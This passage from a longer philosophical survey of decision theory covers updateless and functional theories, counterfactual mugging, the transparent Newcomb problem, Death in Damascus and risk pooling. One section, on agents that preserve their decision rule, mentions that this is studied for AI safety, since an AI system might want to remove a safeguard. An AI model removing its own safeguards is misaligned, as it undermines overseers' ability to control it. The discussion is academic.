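Once Ada learns that her costs are low, she would rather contribute 1 than the 2 that the best policy requires. If Ben does his part, contributing 1 would give her a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5. She knew she would learn something about her costs, and she still wants the same things, but she now has a reason to abandon a policy she endorsed. Several well-known puzzles show that one person can face the same conflict alone.

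### Counterfactual mugging

The starkest of them is in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest being who can predict how people would behave in situations that never arise, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money, and nothing else depends on her answer.

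Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After she hears the result, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing.

Under CDT she refuses, because paying causes only the loss. Under EDT she also refuses. Paying would be evidence that she would have received $10,000 on heads, but she already knows the coin landed tails. Under timeless decision theory she refuses too, because once she has updated on the result, no output of her algorithm can bring her the $10,000. Under an updateless theory she pays, because she still gives each side of the coin its prior probability of one half.

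A causal decision theorist may have a reason to pay if Omega predicts people by simulating them. When the coin lands heads, Omega would have to tell a simulated agent that it landed tails, so anyone who hears "tails" might be that simulation. If she gives probability *s* to being the simulation and cares only about how much money the real agent ends up with, paying is worth *s* × $10,000 − (1 − *s*) × $100, which is positive if *s* is more than about 1%. The argument fails if Omega predicts in some other way, or if each version of the agent cares only about herself.

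In a symmetrical version of the case, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then hands over $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. This seems to give a stronger reason to pay, since someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. But this agent doesn't yet know whether she will receive the $10,000. If she would probably reason the same way about heads and tails, paying is evidence that the money is coming, and EDT recommends paying as long as it raises the chance of getting the money by more than one percentage point. The symmetrical case is therefore another Newcomb problem, and it doesn't show why anyone should pay when she knows that no reward will follow.

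### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem

Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker dying in the desert without any cash. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver has no way to enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the hitchhiker, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

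If the hitchhiker knows what she would do in the city, and the driver is equally accurate about payers and non-payers, the two policies have these expected values in dollars:

- paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- not paying: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

When the hitchhiker reaches the city, she knows that keeping the $1,000 will not send her back to the desert. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping it, while an updateless theory recommends paying. But a hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT can foresee that she will keep the money, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her behind.

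The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. The agent can see that both boxes are full. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both full. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the second yields $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking both.

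Leaving the $1,000 when the second box is full is a much better policy than always taking both boxes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, because an agent who finds the second box empty can still take the $1,000. Always taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent following FDT recognises that the predictor has modelled the reasoning she is now going through. If that reasoning led to two-boxing, she would probably be looking at an empty box. She therefore leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million.

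Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as inconsistent, because the two problems are equivalent. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff in the transparent Newcomb problem gives exactly the hitchhiker's figures, −10,990 and −990,000. They suspect that people respond to the framing, since one story draws attention to death in the desert and the other to money left in a box. The hitchhiker would also be betraying someone who saved her life if she didn't pay. If she cares about that, her utilities differ from those stated, and even a causal decision theorist may tell her to pay. A fairer test of the theories would replace the driver with an unfeeling machine whose only goal is for her to burn the money.

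### The toxin puzzle

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, a billionaire will give an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she qualifies, the money will be in her account in the morning. She is then free to change her mind. The rules forbid tricks such as a side bet that would give her another reason to drink.

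Suppose a day's illness is as bad as losing $1,000. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $999,000. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be worth $1,000,000, but Kavka thought a clear-headed agent could not do this. She knows tonight that she will have no reason to drink tomorrow, and she cannot sincerely intend to do what she is sure she won't do.

By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, so CDT and EDT both recommend not drinking the toxin. An agent who expects to follow that advice fails the scan. An updateless agent would drink, so she can form the intention and become a millionaire. This assumes that her intention at midnight depends on what her decision procedure will output in the afternoon. If she could trick herself into expecting to drink, the best policy would be to do so and then pour the toxin away.

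### Bomb

MacAskill designed a case in which the updateless recommendation looks much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict her choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was Right. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion (10<sup>24</sup>) predictions, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice cannot affect her reputation or any later prediction.

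CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. Under FDT, as MacAskill interprets it, the agent takes Left. If her algorithm yielded "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing *D* dollars, a policy of taking Left costs *D*/10<sup>24</sup> dollars on average, while a policy of taking Right always costs $100. Left is the better policy unless *D* is greater than 10<sup>26</sup>.

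One commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. An agent with this policy who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and under an updateless theory she should pay the $100, just as she should under CDT.

If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the real agent can't be sure she is not the simulation. Suppose a simulated explosion hurts nobody and she cares only about herself as she now is. If she is simulated, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left kills her, so she should still take Right. The updateless argument for Left includes the $100 that her choice as a simulation would save a real agent. It works only if she cares about what happens to other versions of herself, or judges the policy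 before she knows which version she is.

### Coins and predictors

In the table, the last column lists what determines whether the agent ends up facing the choice.

| | What she knows | CDT and EDT | Updateless theories | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | Keep the $100 | Pay | A coin |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is safe in the city | Keep the $1,000 | Pay | A prediction |
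| Transparent Newcomb | Both boxes are full | Take both | Leave the $1,000 | A prediction |
| Toxin | The money is in her account | Don't drink | Drink | A scan of her intention |
| Bomb (simulation saw a bomb) | There is a bomb in Left | Take Right | Take Left | A prediction |

Omega also makes a prediction, but the prediction doesn't affect who gets asked for money. If 1,000 hitchhikers would pay the driver and 1,000 would not, about 990 of the payers and about 10 of the others reach the city. If Omega meets 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would not, about 500 of each hear that the coin landed tails.

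A hitchhiker in the city can therefore reason that she is probably there because she is willing to pay. Someone who hears "tails" can't reason this way, because Omega would have asked her whether or not she was willing to pay. Her willingness affects only what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. Someone can therefore consistently pay the driver, because refusers hardly ever get a lift, and still refuse Omega.

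The argument for paying the driver is strongest if she never makes mistakes. Nobody can then reach the city and keep the money, so an agent who considers keeping it is considering something that will not happen. If she is right 99% of the time, a few people do keep it, and each ends up $1,000 richer than a payer who reaches the city.

### Resolute choice and cohesive decision theory

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen set out in full his theory of resolute choice, which explains how an agent can rationally keep to a plan that she would not choose afresh. He compared resolute choice with myopic and sophisticated choice. A myopic hitchhiker promises to pay without considering whether she will want to later, and then keeps the money. A sophisticated hitchhiker predicts that she will keep the money, so she rules out any plan that involves paying. With the figures above, she would spend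 up to $979,010 on a device that forced her to pay. A resolute hitchhiker decides in the desert to pay, and in the city she pays because she decided to, so she doesn't need the device.

McClennen rejected separability, the principle that an agent should choose at each point as she would if her decision problem had begun there. A hitchhiker who woke up in the city with no history would have no reason to give a stranger $1,000, so separability implies that the real hitchhiker has no reason to either. McClennen argued that an agent who ignores her earlier plans does worse by her own standards, because she has to spend resources on binding herself or give up plans she would like to carry out.

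David Gauthier also defended keeping to plans, but he later held that an agent should carry out a plan only if she will then be better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test because she has lost $1,000 instead of her life. The toxin drinker also passes, since she is ill but rich. An agent who pays Omega after tails fails, because she would have been $100 better off without the plan. An agent who carries out a threat that failed to deter anyone also fails.

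Resolute choice also requires that the agent made a plan. In Nesov's story, Omega appears after the toss, and the agent may never have thought about such offers. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) doesn't require a plan. An agent who follows it evaluates whole policies, which Meacham calls comprehensive strategies, using the probabilities she would have had before she received any evidence. She then does what the best policy prescribes for her present situation, so she pays Omega even if she never planned to.

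Meacham was responding to a defence of standard decision theory on which, if a theory leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, the problem is their inability to do so and not the theory. His proposal makes binding unnecessary, because the agent acts as she would have bound herself to act. It is closely related to updateless decision theory, and it allows strategies to be evaluated either causally or evidentially.

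### Knowingly making things worse

MacAskill objects that updateless theories violate a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what each of her acts would lead to should choose the act with the highest utility. She has no uncertainty, so she doesn't need any version of expected utility theory to decide. MacAskill considers the reply that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of outcomes, and answers that a very similar principle would cover near-certainty.

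Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is sure that she will never be in this position again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane for her to take this advice, since she is already facing blackmail and avoiding it "isn't on the table". He adds that refusing gets its high value from situations where nobody blackmails her and she has nothing to refuse.

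The stakes are higher when deterrence fails. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give the example of mutually assured destruction, in which the promise of retaliation prevents attacks. An agent who follows CDT or EDT cannot credibly make that promise if retaliating has any downside. An updateless agent can, but if the attack comes anyway, she has to retaliate even though it helps nobody.

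Defenders of updateless theories reply that the agent would have endorsed the act beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents who follow CDT or EDT would bind themselves to one-box if they had advance notice of a transparent Newcomb problem. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is rational to behave as though one had. A causal decision theorist can answer, as in the original Newcomb problem, that only the binding causes the predictor to fill the box. Leaving the $1,000 without being bound is like paying an insurer after a year without a fire, when no contract requires it.

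The reply from prior endorsement is weaker against someone who refuses to pay Omega. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who acts as though she had bound herself will usually find that the predictor treated her as if she had. But an agent who hears "tails" and refuses turns out not to have been bound, and she keeps her $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information, arguing that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Yet an EDT agent about to look into the two boxes would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, one-boxing blind is worth $990,000 and looking first is worth $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. An FDT agent would gain nothing from one. This is a real drawback of EDT, but game theorists are used to cases in which information harms someone because others respond to her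 having it. Here, the predictor responds to what the agent would do with the information.

A different reply appeals to how well agents do across all cases. Abram Demski argued, in response to MacAskill, that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. He calls this the problem's "construction" and proposes judging agents by how well they do under it. In Bomb, the construction includes a predictor who almost never makes mistakes. Among agents whose policy is to take Left, about 10<sup>24</sup> save $100 for every one who burns to death.

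Someone designing an agent, or deciding what kind of person to become, has good reason to consider the whole range of situations. It is harder to see why the agent in front of the bomb should, since the $100 savings all go to agents in other situations. She could regard those agents as versions of herself and care about them, but expected utility theory also allows her to care only about what will really happen to her.

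An agent can get the benefits of a good policy without our calling the later act rational. MacAskill, like the causal theorists who would cultivate a disposition to one-box, thinks it can be right to become someone who pays the driver and still wrong to pay. Schwarz suggests changing what agents want. Under CDT, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent who follows CDT and cares about what happens to others. His proposal doesn't lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise in practice.

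*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) keeps the updateless recommendations but attributes them to something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as outside decision theory. This makes paying the driver easy to understand, because the hitchhiker's past self made a promise and relied on her to keep it. But a past self who had never heard of Omega has a much weaker claim to cooperation.

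Both sides agree that it is better to be someone who pays the driver and that people who can bind themselves to pay should do so. They disagree over whether the payment is "rational" or "irrational but the product of a rational disposition". This disagreement is more than verbal, because the two descriptions support different decisions when the hitchhiker is at the cash machine and has to choose whether to hand over $1,000.

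### How much information to set aside

An agent who judges policies from an earlier standpoint has to choose which standpoint to use. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of one half come from in the case for paying Omega. They are the probabilities that someone would assign after hearing about the offer but before learning how the coin landed. An agent whom Omega surprises may never have been in that position, since she learned of the offer and the result together. To reason from that position, she must set aside the result while keeping everything she now knows about Omega.

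This becomes stranger if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because some distant digit is odd, and would have given the agent $10,000 if the digit had been even and the agent was someone who would pay when it was odd. To assign each possibility a probability of one half, the agent has to set aside a truth of arithmetic. Some people would do that for the billionth digit. Hardly anyone would pay because the first digit, 3, is odd, though an agent who set aside all knowledge of pi would treat the two offers alike. An agent who also set aside its knowledge of simple sums, such as 6288 + 1048, could hardly calculate an expected utility.

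It is also unclear how far back in her life the agent should go. If she judges policies by what she believed as a child, she may have to act on a religion that she has since rejected. If the hitchhiker goes back to the day before her trip, a policy of refusing every lift might look best, because it would have discouraged her from entering the desert. In Meacham's theory, the agent goes back further and judges policies by the probabilities she would have had without any evidence. Nobody remembers having such probabilities, and philosophers disagree about what they should be.

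The choice matters because an earlier standpoint includes possibilities that the agent has since ruled out. A participant in the *counterfactual mugging* discussion on LessWrong imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. An agent opens a magic box from which No-mega will emerge with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega will emerge and toss the coin. Using Nesov's figures, the policies are worth:

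- paying Omega: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
- refusing: *p* × $10,000

Paying is the better policy only if *p* is less than about 0.33. Suppose *p* is 0.4. Omega emerges, the coin lands tails, and the agent refuses because refusing was worth $4,000 and paying only $2,970. She now knows No-mega is not there, but under an updateless theory the reward No-mega would have given her still counts. If she had thought *p* was 0.2, she would have paid.

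Now suppose that no magic box exists, and that the 0.4 comes from a superstition she has abandoned. An agent who updates can drop the superstition once the evidence against it is strong enough. An updateless agent who uses her old probabilities keeps acting on it, because her policy would have done well in a world she no longer believes in. She could use better probabilities instead, but she would then be letting some of what she has learned change her standpoint, and would need a reason to exclude the result of Omega's toss.

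### When updateless agents use what they learn

An updateless agent can still act on evidence. MacAskill imagined someone who originally expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and found she prefers hummus. He objected that if she judges her options by her earlier probabilities, she should choose avocado. Demski replied that even by her earlier probabilities, the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like" is better than "eat avocado whatever happens", and under that policy she chooses hummus. As with the walker's umbrella, updating and following the best policy give the same result, because her enjoyment of one sandwich doesn't depend on what she would have chosen if she had preferred the other.

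Demski and colleagues explain when evidence should affect an agent's choice in a counterfactual mugging. In their version, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, pays $100 to agents who would have paid the $10 on heads. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent watches some trial tosses before the real one. The right policy depends on what Omega considers when the real toss lands tails.

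If Omega considers only what she would have done after the trial tosses she actually saw, she should use those tosses to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is less than 10/11. After eight heads in eight trials, her estimate is 9/10, so she should pay. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12, so she should refuse.

Alternatively, Omega might give her the $100 with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying, across all the sequences of trial tosses she could have seen. She should then pay no matter what tosses she sees, even a hundred heads. Being willing to pay in that case slightly raises her chance of getting the $100 whenever the real toss lands tails, including when the trials went differently.

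Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent should act as though she had updated on a piece of information exactly when Omega's reasoning takes that information into account. This partly answers the question of how much information to set aside. The agent does not have to pick a moment in her past, because the structure of the problem determines which information can safely affect her act. But she still needs probabilities for how Omega reasons and for whether she might have met Omega or No-mega.

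### Agents who preserve their own decision rule

The same paper examines when an agent would want to change the way it decides. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They study this because of AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if an AI system wants to remove it. An updateless agent already acts the way it would have wanted to commit itself to acting, so one might expect it to have no reason to bind or rewrite itself.

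They prove this for agents who choose whole policies, assuming that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy on which the agent rewrites its own later conduct, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, and so is worth just as much. Rewriting is therefore never strictly better. The assumption rules out environments that reward or punish agents for the way they think.

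Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is less satisfying than it looks, because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation. Realistic agents have to work out some of their choices when the time comes. For agents that choose one output at a time, they assume that coordination failures like Whiff and Poof's don't happen. In their most developed proof, the agent has to estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it knew what it would choose, though it doesn't have to know. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

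These results don't protect an agent from a foolish prior. In the theorems, every policy is valued by the agent's own prior, so an updateless agent who started with a superstition about No-mega would see no advantage in rewriting itself to ignore No-mega. The problem is worse for agents who haven't had time to think and so are uncertain about logic and mathematics. Demski and colleagues describe the prior of such an agent as "terrible". Its early beliefs can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made at the start are basically arbitrary.

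They would like such an agent to act as though it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. It could then use information about one possibility to guide its acts there, as long as those acts had a negligible effect on how likely the other possibilities were and how well things went in them. That would let it eat the hummus and still pay Omega. They have not yet found a way to guarantee this for an agent that learns by thinking, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent has only worked something out.

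## Regret over one's own choice and over long shots

Someone who pays Omega after tails may be sorry that the coin landed tails and still endorse her policy. In other cases, an agent has reason to regret a choice before she sees its result, because the choice itself is evidence that a different act would have served her better.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed in 1983 that acts must be ratifiable, a requirement that excludes such choices. An act is ratifiable if, once the agent supposes that she has decided on it, no other act has a higher expected utility. She updates on that supposition, then compares carrying out the decision with doing something else at the last moment.

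In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who has decided to one-box is 99% sure that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth $990,000, and switching to both boxes is worth $991,000. If she has decided to two-box, two-boxing is worth $11,000 and switching is worth $10,000. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so an evidential decision theorist who requires ratifiability agrees with CDT. Khan (2023) notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that critics have judged this and similar attempts to reconcile the two theories unsuccessful, and extends a newer attempt by Simon Huttegger. One difficulty is that some problems have no ratifiable act.

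### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known of these problems in 1978. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor. Yesterday he predicted which city she would choose, and he must wait for her there. She will live only if they are in different cities. Once she decides on a city, she can be sure that Death is there and that the other city is safe. *Death in Damascus*, a page on the Alignment Forum, notes that the dilemma can send some decision theories into an infinite loop.

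Levinstein and Soares make Damascus slightly more attractive by charging the traveller $1 to reach Aleppo. They value her life at $1,000. If *q* is her probability that Death is in Damascus, her options under CDT are worth:

- staying: 1,000 × (1 − *q*)
- fleeing: 1,000 × *q* − 1

A traveller who is 90% sure that she will stay is also 90% sure that Death is in Damascus, so staying looks worth $100 and fleeing looks worth $899. As she becomes more inclined to flee, she becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing looks worse. The two options are equally good when *q*, her probability of staying, is 0.5005. Making one city much more pleasant shifts this point but doesn't remove the conflict. If fleeing cost $200, the options would be equally good at *q* = 0.6. A traveller who then stayed with probability 0.6, using a mental coin whose outcome Death could foresee, would still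 die every time, and 40% of the time she would pay $200 first.

She should stay according to both EDT and FDT. Under EDT, she can expect to die whether she stays or flees, and fleeing also costs her $1. Under FDT, fleeing wouldn't save her, because Death has modelled her decision procedure and would be in Aleppo if it yielded "flee".

Whether she should regret staying depends on how she reads "if I had fled". On the causal reading she would have lived, but on FDT's reading she would have died in Aleppo with a dollar less, so she has nothing to regret.

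### Egan's cases and Joyce's reply

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT can recommend an act that the agent should expect to turn out badly. In James Joyce's version of Egan's Murder Lesion case, a woman is aiming a gun at Alfred, a despot, and cares only about whether her fellow citizens will be better off. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Levinstein and Soares assign a value of 10 to shooting and hitting, 0 to not shooting, and −30 to shooting and missing, because Alfred would then take revenge.

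If she gives herself the average 20% chance of having the lesion, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, and CDT seems to tell her to shoot. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and at that probability shooting is worth about −16.7. EDT uses this figure from the start and recommends not shooting.

Joyce replied to Egan in 2012 that the causal calculation stopped too early. CDT requires an agent to use all the causally relevant evidence freely available to her, which includes how attractive each act looks as she deliberates. When shooting looks good, she becomes more confident that she will shoot, and so more confident that she has the lesion, which makes shooting look worse. The reverse happens when she leans against shooting. With these frequencies, her beliefs settle when she is about 32% confident that she will shoot. Her probability of having the lesion is then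 1/4, and both acts are worth 0.

Joyce holds that the agent may then perform either act, or toss a coin with any bias to decide. Frank Arntzenius, who defends a similar view, thinks that CDT ultimately tells her only what to believe about her choice, not which act is rational. On Joyce's reply, CDT no longer requires her to shoot but still permits it, and anyone who agrees with Egan that shooting is clearly wrong will object to that. A defender can answer that the two-thirds figure describes everyone who shoots, including people who never deliberated, and that an agent who has taken account of everything her deliberation reveals is entitled to a different estimate.

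In another of Egan's cases, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather not die. Suppose that pressing is worth 1 if she is not a psychopath and −99 if she is. Pressing then looks attractive only while she thinks she is less than 1% likely to be one. If all pressers are psychopaths and no refusers are, her beliefs settle when she is 1% confident that she will press. Levinstein and Soares consider this close to the right verdict, though she might still press after tossing a heavily biased coin.

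FDT's verdict depends on what makes someone a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares suggest that psychopathy is a matter of what a person would do in various circumstances, which her decision procedure determines. If the procedure yielded "press", she would be a psychopath, so she refrains. They acknowledge other ways to model the case. If psychopathy is instead a condition that merely influences her, like the lesion, changing the procedure's output would not change whether she has it. A defender of FDT then has to say which part of the agent's reasoning the condition affects, as in the smoking lesion problem.

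In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends CDT in every version of Newcomb's problem he considers, but grants that it can be unstable in Newcomb insurance, a variant with sequential choices. He says that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

### Principles against regret

Arntzenius proposed in 2008 that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. A traveller who firmly decides on either city violates this principle if she reads "if I had gone to the other city" causally. If she remains undecided, with her beliefs balanced, she has no particular regret to foresee. But the balance ends when she finds out what she is doing, since if she sees that she is staying, for instance, she becomes certain that Death is in Damascus.

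Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, considers the principle that a decision is irrational if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret not deciding otherwise. The principle supports two-boxing, because someone who has just decided to take one box can see that she is leaving $1,000 behind.

Pruss then gives a counterexample that needs no extraordinary powers. An agent may take one of two opaque boxes. A predictor has put $1,000 in whichever box he predicted she would leave, and he is right slightly more often than not. Whichever box she picks, she will then think that the money is more likely to be in the other one. Pruss is inclined to conclude that the principle is false, though someone might instead conclude that the agent faces a real dilemma in which every option is irrational.

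He suggests a weaker principle, that learning you have *rationally* made a decision never makes regretting it rationally required. He says that in the two-box story, choosing A and choosing B are each neither rational nor irrational, so the weaker principle does not apply. In Newcomb's problem, it still implies that one-boxing is not rational, but it no longer implies that two-boxing is rational.

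Neither principle gives an independent argument against one-boxing. A one-boxer who accepts FDT's counterfactuals believes that the opaque box would probably have been empty if she had decided otherwise. She has no reason for regret unless she already holds the prediction fixed, as CDT does.

### The unpredictable coin

In 2014, Arif Ahmed changed the Damascus problem by adding a merchant who offers to sell the traveller a truly random coin for $1. Travel to either city is free. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. She will certainly die if she chooses a city herself, but she has a 50% chance of survival if she buys the coin and uses it to choose.

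Under EDT, she buys the coin because choosing for herself is worth $0 and using the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. She also buys it under FDT, because Death's location depends on her procedure's output but not on the coin. Under either theory, she would pay up to $500 for it.

Under CDT, the coin is also worth $499. But staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *q*) and going is worth $1,000 × *q*, so at least one of them is always worth $500 or more. *Dicing with death*, a post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, illustrates this with a traveller who is completely undecided and thinks she would have a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so the coin seems to offer nothing for its price. She therefore bases her decision on a 50% chance of survival while being certain that, without the coin, she won't survive. A causal decision theorist can say that the 50% chance concerns what would happen if she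 were to go to a city, while the certainty concerns what will happen given that she does.

Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse the coin, though they allow that some version of CDT might recommend buying it. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) defends CDT against the example and calls its correlation between Death and the traveller "uncanny". But the same conflict arises in Pruss's story, where the predictor could be an observant friend. If the friend is right 60% of the time, an agent who picks a box herself gets $400 on average, and one who uses a coin the friend can't predict gets $500. Under EDT she would pay up to $100 for the coin, but under CDT she would pay nothing if her beliefs have settled at 50% for each box.

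Levinstein and Soares also describe a case in which the option with the best available result is worse than the others no matter where Death is waiting. The traveller can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she will talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
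| Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Under CDT she never climbs, so she dies in one of the cities with nothing. Under EDT and FDT she climbs and gets $500. Olympus is not ratifiable, because once she has decided to climb she can expect $1,000 from either city. Levinstein and Soares regard this as a more general counterexample to CDT than the coin. It is unlikely to persuade a committed two-boxer, who already accepts that a dominated option can leave people better off.

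### Long shots

An agent can also be disappointed with a choice that gave her no new information. In a case adapted from Wilkinson's *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022), a rescuer can either save one person from drowning for certain or spin a roulette wheel with 37 numbers and save 40 people if it lands on 0. (Wilkinson's versions have 37 and 38 people instead of 40.) Spinning saves about 1.08 people on average (40/37), but 97.3% of the time it saves nobody.

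If she spins and fails, that is not evidence that she chose badly, since she expected to fail. She also learns very little about the wheel. Suppose she had thought the wheel equally likely to be fair or rigged never to land on 0. After one failure, her probability that it is fair falls from 50% to 49.3%. After 370 failures in a row, it would be about 0.004%, and spinning again would be a mistake.

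Whether she should have spun depends on her attitude to risk. Expected utility theory does not require her to maximise the expected number of people saved. If her utility is the square root of the number saved, the certain rescue is worth 1 and spinning is worth √40/37, or about 0.17. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory can also favour the certain rescue. It starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability and each life counts equally, spinning is worth 40 × (1/37)², or about 0.03.

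### Pooling the risk across similar agents

The picture changes if many agents face the same choice and each has a separate wheel.

| Agents | Saved for certain | Average saved by spinning | Chance that spinning saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 97.3% |
| 37 | 37 | 40 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,081 | 32% |
| 370,000 | 370,000 | 400,000 | less than one in a trillion |

If 370,000 agents spin, the standard deviation of the number saved is about 3,950. The certain total of 370,000 is therefore more than seven standard deviations below the average total from spinning, though about 360,000 of the agents who spin still save nobody.

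Wilkinson argues that evidential decision theorists, when making moral decisions, have to consider all the agents in the universe who face similar choices. There are many such agents, and an agent's own choice is evidence about theirs. If she cares equally about everyone who might be saved, however far away, she is in effect choosing between a great many certain rescues and a great many spins. Someone might object that she can already predict what similar agents will do from her own desires, so her choice gives her no further evidence. Wilkinson replies that her choice also shows how she responds to those desires, and similar agents are likely to respond the same way.

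The number of agents needed for spinning to be better depends on how she treats risk. With square-root utility, 1,000 are more than enough, since spinning then has an expected utility of about 32.7, compared with 31.6 for the certain rescues. With the squared probabilities of the risk-weighted example, about 2,000 are needed. (For a prize of 38 lives, Wilkinson states that 1,000 repetitions suffice under both theories, but the risk-weighted one needs about 16,500.) If the utility of saving *v* lives is 1 − 2<sup>−*v*</sup>, the certain rescues are better for a group of any size.

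Wilkinson therefore appeals to cosmological theories on which there are infinitely many similar agents. If the spins are independent, the option with the better average then produces the better overall outcome with probability 1, given a plausible way of comparing infinite totals. Wilkinson claims that even a 0.1% chance that there are infinitely many such agents makes evidentialists act as if they were risk-neutral, unless they are extremely risk-averse. Agents who tend to do the opposite of what an evidentialist does weaken the effect, but reverse it only if they are the majority.

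Spinning can be the better choice even without correlation between agents. Someone with square-root utility who cares about the total, and who knows that hundreds of thousands of others will be saved whatever she does, values each extra life almost equally, so she will spin even under CDT. On the risk-weighted theory, her best choice depends on what the others do. If the other 369,999 agents all make the certain rescue, spinning gives her a total worth 369,999.03, while joining them gives 370,000. If they all spin, she does better by spinning too. Everyone playing safe and everyone spinning are therefore both stable, like the two patterns open to Whiff and Poof. An agent who evaluates a policy for the whole group prefers that everyone spin, which is worth nearly 398,000.

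### Zhao's rule for everyone

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues for much the same conclusion without relying on EDT. A disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all, and the other will certainly save 400. Zhao thinks it seems permissible to take the safer option once. But if officials face 100 independent outbreaks like this, the chance that always taking the risky option saves fewer people is below 2%. (Zhao gives 2.8%, which includes ties.)

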